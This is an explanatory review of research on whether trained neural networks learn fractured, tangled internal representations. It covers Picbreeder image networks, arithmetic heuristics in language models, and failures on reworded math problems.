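The main evidence comes from tiny networks that each draw a single picture. The network receives a pixel's position and its distance from the center, and calculates the pixel's color. Each neuron, a unit within the network, computes one number for every pixel, so researchers can draw a picture of what each neuron does. Nobody can do this for a language model because it has far too many possible inputs.

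Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor chose favorites from 15 pictures, often with no particular picture in mind, and the software altered and combined the networks behind the favorites to make the next 15. The networks started small and gained parts over the generations. Kumar and colleagues studied three of the resulting networks, which produced pictures of a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

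For comparison, they converted each evolved network into a standard layered network that does the same calculation. They replaced its weights, the parameters that connect the neurons, with random numbers. Then they trained it by gradient descent, the method of small repeated adjustments that developers also use in pretraining, to copy the picture. After 100,000 steps, the trained network drew a skull that looked the same as the original.

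In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and separate neurons corresponded to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, most neurons showed an irregular patchwork, and the left and right sides matched only in the final picture.

Kumar and colleagues suggest that the order of learning explains much of this. The images the skull evolved from became symmetric long before they looked like a skull, so every later feature built on that symmetry. The network trained by gradient descent learned the finished picture directly, and it learned the two sides separately.

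### Varying one weight

To test how a network is organized, the team varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture for each value. In the evolved skull, one weight changed the height of the mouth and another made an eye wink. In the evolved apple, one weight swung the stem from side to side. In the trained networks, such changes usually broke the symmetry or distorted the whole picture. One weight that changed the size of the trained apple also changed its stem.

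The researchers picked the published examples to show each network at its best, but they say the examples are representative, and they released the full set. To check whether the trained networks might be orderly in combinations of weights instead of single ones, they varied random combinations. The evolved network's skull image still changed sensibly, and the trained network's still lost its structure. The disorder also appeared in networks with a more standard type of neuron.

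However, the test favors the evolved networks. Picbreeder's software made new pictures partly by changing weights, and visitors kept the ones they liked. A network whose picture changed sensibly when its weights changed was therefore more likely to have descendants. Gradient descent only trained a network to match the pixels of one picture, and nothing in that objective favored networks that still produce good skulls when their weights change.

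The experiment shows that two networks can produce almost the same output from very different representations, and that ordinary training doesn't always produce the tidy one. It doesn't show what happens with more data or larger networks. Training on thousands of skulls might lead a network to store symmetry once, because every example would share it. Kumar and colleagues didn't test this. They accept the possibility, but say that more examples could also just produce more fracture with a lower loss.

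### Making trained networks tidier

Later studies suggest that gradient descent can produce more orderly networks under the right conditions. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) turned the one-weight test into a score in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*. They changed each nonzero weight slightly and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed, for example, a skull. The score is the share of weights for which the answer was yes. A weight that does nothing would also raise the score, so a high score doesn't always mean the network is well organized.

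Three standard methods of removing weights from a trained network gave scores of 0 on all three pictures. The team's own method, which removes neurons that nearly duplicate others in the same layer, gave scores of at least 0.05. It cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining neurons showed clearer symmetry. For each picture, the score peaked at an intermediate number of layers.

Do and colleagues argue that scaling alone tends to produce fractured networks, because tidy solutions become a smaller share of all possible solutions as networks get wider. For a picture that needs P basic parts, and a network with L layers of W neurons, they give this upper limit on the share:

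share ≤ W! / ((W − P)! × W^(P(L−1)))

With three or more layers, the limit falls towards zero as W grows. With two layers it rises towards 1, although the paper says it falls to zero there too. The formula also conflicts with the paper's claim that nearly all solutions are tidy in the smallest suitable network. For seven parts with two inputs each, that network has three layers of 14 neurons, and the limit is about 1.6 in a billion. Moreover, the share of tidy solutions doesn't determine which solutions training will find. The experiments on depth and wiring are more convincing than this argument about scale.

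In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), including Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley from the original team, added a smaller network that tries to compress and reconstruct the main network's activity. They penalized the main network for activity that the smaller one couldn't reconstruct. Regular patterns are easier to compress, so the penalty encourages them. Some butterfly networks trained this way had much more symmetric neurons, but the results varied with the random starting weights.

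They also tried the penalty on a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, trained to do division modulo 97. Without the penalty, the transformer typically fitted its training examples within 1,000 training steps but took a median of 98,000 to get at least 99% of unseen problems right. Researchers call this delayed success grokking. The most effective version of the penalty reduced the median to 8,000 steps.

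This is good evidence that the penalty speeds up generalization, but regularity may not fully explain the speedup. In some versions, a second network with fixed random weights also cut the time to generalize by more than half. Both the ordinary and the penalized transformer eventually solved nearly all the unseen problems, so the experiment doesn't show that the penalty makes a fully trained model more reliable.

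People may not be essential to the Picbreeder result either. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) reran the process with AI models choosing the pictures. Changing the weights of the network that produced one skull gave fairly smooth variations that mostly still looked like skulls, though no weight neatly controlled the mouth or the eyes.

### From pictures to language models

The hypothesis is much less certain for language models, because researchers can't inspect every neuron's response to every input. Kumar and colleagues rely mainly on odd inconsistencies in the models' answers. They asked GPT-3 to add 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, and it correctly answered 9 on all three tries. When they asked about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 on all three. They take this as evidence that GPT-3 had different mechanisms for adding different things.

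GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. Kumar and colleagues say that it may have developed a single mechanism for addition, or it may have special cases for more kinds of object. It is hard to tell which from its answers. Suppose a fractured model has separate counting rules that work for 99 of 100 kinds of object. A test that samples 20 of the 100 kinds has an 80% chance of missing the one that fails, and the model would then look exactly like one with a general rule.

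This makes the hypothesis hard to refute from behavior alone, because consistent answers don't count against it, even though inconsistent ones count in its favor. Inconsistency can also have other causes, such as tokenization or one of two apparently similar requests being harder than the other. In another of the team's examples, GPT-4o could replace every other number in a list but not every other word in a sentence. The second task is harder if the model also tries to keep the sentence grammatical, as it seems to have done.

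Sheppard and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on current language models is mixed. Other researchers have found orderly geometric structures in models' hidden states for counting, colors and days of the week, which suggests that models represent these subjects in a well-organized way. As evidence of tangled representations, Sheppard and colleagues cite the drop in GPT-5's success when Dong and colleagues varied its instructions, but its success fell much less when the prompts were only reworded.

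Sheppard and colleagues suggest that the amount of training data may explain the mixture, with representations of common subjects becoming unified and those of rare subjects staying fractured. Kumar and colleagues also expect most fracture at the frontiers of knowledge, where there is little text to learn from. If so, training on more data would leave fewer subjects fractured, and users would encounter the remaining ones mostly in little-documented areas. Neither team measured this in language models.

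### How models subtract 68 from 226

Arithmetic offers more direct evidence, because researchers can examine a model's neurons while it does a sum. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) examines whether Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J use a general procedure, like the column method children learn, or memorize the answers.

"Arithmetic Without Algorithms: Language Models Solve Math With a Bag of Heuristics" found that models do arithmetic using something between memorized answers and a general algorithm, which it calls a bag of heuristics. Individual neurons respond to simple patterns in the numbers and make certain answers more likely. For 226 − 68, one neuron in Llama 3 8B responds because the answer is between 150 and 180, and raises the probability of answers in that range. Other neurons respond to patterns in the digits or to remainders after division.

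The table shows how such rules can combine. The first rule is the one the researchers found for this sum, and the other two are invented examples of the same general kinds. Each rule here gives one point to every answer that fits it, but in a real model the neurons contribute different amounts.

| Rule | 152 | 158 | 168 | 258 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is between 150 and 180 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
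| Answer leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Middle digit is 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

No single rule gives the answer, but 158 gets the most support.

In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the middle and later layers were enough to account for most of the model's arithmetic, and 91% of these neurons matched a recognizable rule. Each rule was tested by switching off all of its neurons. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, on sums where the rule applied, and by less on other sums. Switching off neurons for several rules relevant to a sum lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons for irrelevant rules.

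On average, the model had slightly more relevant rules for the sums it got wrong than for those it got right, but in the wrong sums the rules gave the correct answer slightly less total support. Some rules also had gaps. For example, a neuron that responds to most even numbers might not respond to 226.

A patchwork of rules like this can fail on unexpected problems, but it isn't necessarily brittle. If one set of rules always narrowed the answer to a range of ten consecutive numbers and another always gave the last digit, together they would solve every sum. How reliable the rules are matters more than whether they resemble a method taught in school. The researchers chose the categories of rule, so they could have missed a more general pattern connecting the neurons.

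Nikankin and colleagues found the same kind of patchwork mechanism in all four models, including both sizes of Llama. They suspect it is more developed in the larger Llama but didn't measure this directly. The 70-billion-parameter model was more accurate than the smaller one at multiplication (99% versus 84%) but less accurate at division (73% versus 92%). Increasing the number of parameters nearly ninefold therefore didn't replace the patchwork with a general procedure. The models were pretrained, had to answer immediately, and used tokens for whole numbers instead of single digits. Models that write out their working might use a different method.

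The patchwork of rules also appeared early in training. The researchers examined Pythia checkpoints from the point where the model first did arithmetic reasonably well. The rules already explained most of its success then, and they gradually developed into their final form. The researchers found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier, simpler mechanism.

### Why reworded problems fail

Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, examined the internals of three models to see why rewording a problem changes the answer. They used 677 grade-school math problems, each paired with a reworded version. About half of the rewordings changed the characters' names, and the rest changed the format of the numbers, such as from "$5" to "5 dollars". They counted how often a model solved the original but failed the reworded version.

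They then tried to repair the failures. In one test, they copied hidden states from the original problem into the reworded one, at a single layer and only where the two texts differed. If this restored the right answer, the failure must have passed through a narrow point in the model. They also tried methods that adjust the model's hidden states or parameters more generally. The last column gives the best result.

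| Model | Right, then wrong after rewording | Restored by copying at one layer | Best general repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 45.1% | 3 of 60 | 5.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 33.5% | 43 of 60 | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.8% | 0 of 60 | 7.2% |

Han and colleagues call Llama's failures localized, Mistral's distributed and Qwen's entangled. Llama differs greatly from the other two, but the distinction between "distributed" and "entangled" is much weaker. It depends on whether switching off attention layers fixed more failures than switching off the other main type of layer, and the scores were 27 to 21 for Mistral and 24 to 29 for Qwen, out of 60. Differences this small could easily be noise. Kumar and colleagues also use "entangled" to mean something different.

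In all three models, the internal predictions for the two versions diverged at an earlier layer when the answer went from right to wrong. In Mistral, they diverged at layer 9.1 on average in these cases and at layer 11.6 otherwise. The difference then tended to grow from layer to layer.

The failure rates are surprisingly high. Mistral's was 63.1% for changes in number format, so it solved at most 36.9% of the reformatted problems. By contrast, Długosz and colleagues found no significant change in most of the 20 open models they tested with new names and numbers. Some of the failures could be problems with format, because the software looked for each answer after a particular marker. Han and colleagues also count only changes from right to wrong. Counting changes from wrong to right as well would show how much of the effect is general instability.

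These results show that models of nearly the same size can fail in different internal ways. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the results can't show how size affects this. The results do suggest that harder-to-locate failures aren't necessarily more common. Qwen had the fewest failures, but copying at one layer restored none of those tested.

### Comparing representations across sizes

A few studies compare representations in models of different sizes. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes on seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The probes detected more than 100 features of text, such as whether it is in French, and the researchers limited how many neurons each probe could use. If a probe that uses one neuron does as well as one that uses hundreds, the model has concentrated the feature in that neuron.

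On average, larger models represented features more sparsely, using fewer neurons for each. This suggests less entanglement, because a feature with its own neuron is less mixed up with others. The change varied by feature, with some gaining dedicated neurons as models grew, some splitting into finer features, and others changing little or irregularly.

When a larger model uses several neurons where a smaller one used a single neuron, its representations may be either cleaner or more fragmented. Suppose a small model has one neuron for French text, and a larger one has separate neurons for French news and French poetry. The larger model may have learned a useful distinction while still using the same knowledge of French grammar for both, or it may have learned the grammar twice. A probe that detects the two kinds of text can't distinguish these cases, so researchers would have to check whether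 changing how the model handles grammar in one context also changes it in the other.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, measured the overlap between the directions that models use to represent tokens. The average squared overlap roughly halved with each doubling of the model's width, the number of dimensions in its hidden states.

This is close to the minimum that geometry allows. Do and colleagues use a known result, the Welch bound, which applies when a network packs r features into a smaller number of dimensions, d:

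average squared overlap ≥ (r − d) / (d(r − 1))

With 100,000 features, the minimum is about 0.00099 in 1,000 dimensions and 0.00024 in 4,000. When features greatly outnumber dimensions, it is nearly 1/d.

Random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/d. So the result shows that larger models have more room, which should reduce interference between any two features, but not that they organize the features better. A model could store the same rule twice in directions that barely overlap, and so be fractured despite low overlap. Total interference would also stay about the same if a model four times as wide had four times as many features active at once.

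The bound also weakens Kumar and colleagues' suggestion that superposition is probably a consequence of fractured and entangled mechanisms, because some overlap is unavoidable when a network has more features than dimensions, however well organized it is.

Conklin and Smith (2024), in *Representations as Language*, treated the way a model turns sentences into hidden states as a kind of language and used information theory to measure its structure. Larger models were more entangled by one of their measures and less entangled by another. Whether scale makes representations more tangled therefore depends on the measure used.

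Results from ordinary probes are also mixed. In experiments from July 2026, probes for whether a sentence is grammatical succeeded more often in larger models. Aijaz and colleagues' probes for whether a model knew a fact scored lower on larger models. Both trends could be real, because grammar appears in every sentence and most facts appear rarely. But larger models usually have wider hidden states, which give a linear probe more numbers to work with, so without controls a higher score could reflect a more powerful probe.

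### Whether tangled representations replace simpler failures

The evidence doesn't support the idea that scaling replaces simple failures with brittle, complex representations. In arithmetic, the patchwork was already present in models that got most sums wrong, such as GPT-J and Pythia, and remained in a 70-billion-parameter model that got most of them right. Measures of sparsity and overlap suggest that, if anything, features interfere less in larger models. The strongest demonstrations of fractured representations come from far smaller networks.

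A more likely explanation is that larger models often keep the same kind of mechanism but have more rules, or more reliable ones. Their failures would then be rarer and limited to less common cases. To a user, the remaining failures could look like a new and stranger kind of error, even if the representations were no more tangled. This explanation is an inference, because the studies of representations across model sizes didn't measure brittle answers, and most studies of brittle answers didn't look inside the models.

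The missing experiment would measure both brittleness to rewording and fracture in one family of models. Researchers could choose math problems that every model size solves in the original wording, then reword them and count how often each model fails. Using the same problems would prevent larger models from seeming more brittle just because they solve more of them. The researchers could then measure how often copying hidden states at one layer corrects these failures, as Han and colleagues did. They would also need a direct measure of fracture, such as whether switching off the neurons used for a calculation in one wording also disrupts it in another.

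If larger models had more separate mechanisms and failed more often on these problems, that would support the idea that tangled representations replace simpler failures. If they had the same number of separate mechanisms but failed less often, better coverage would be the more likely explanation. If they had fewer separate mechanisms and failed less often, scale would be making the models internally cleaner as well as more accurate.

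The Pythia models make it easier to isolate the effect of size, because they all trained on the same text in the same order, but the 6.9-billion-parameter version got only 30% of simple additions right. Newer families can do the math, but models of different sizes within a family often differ in training too. Comparing existing models would show only whether tangled representations and brittle answers occur together. To find out whether one causes the other, researchers could train language models of several sizes with and without a penalty like the one Sheppard and colleagues used, and check whether the models with less tangled representations fail less often when the wording changes.
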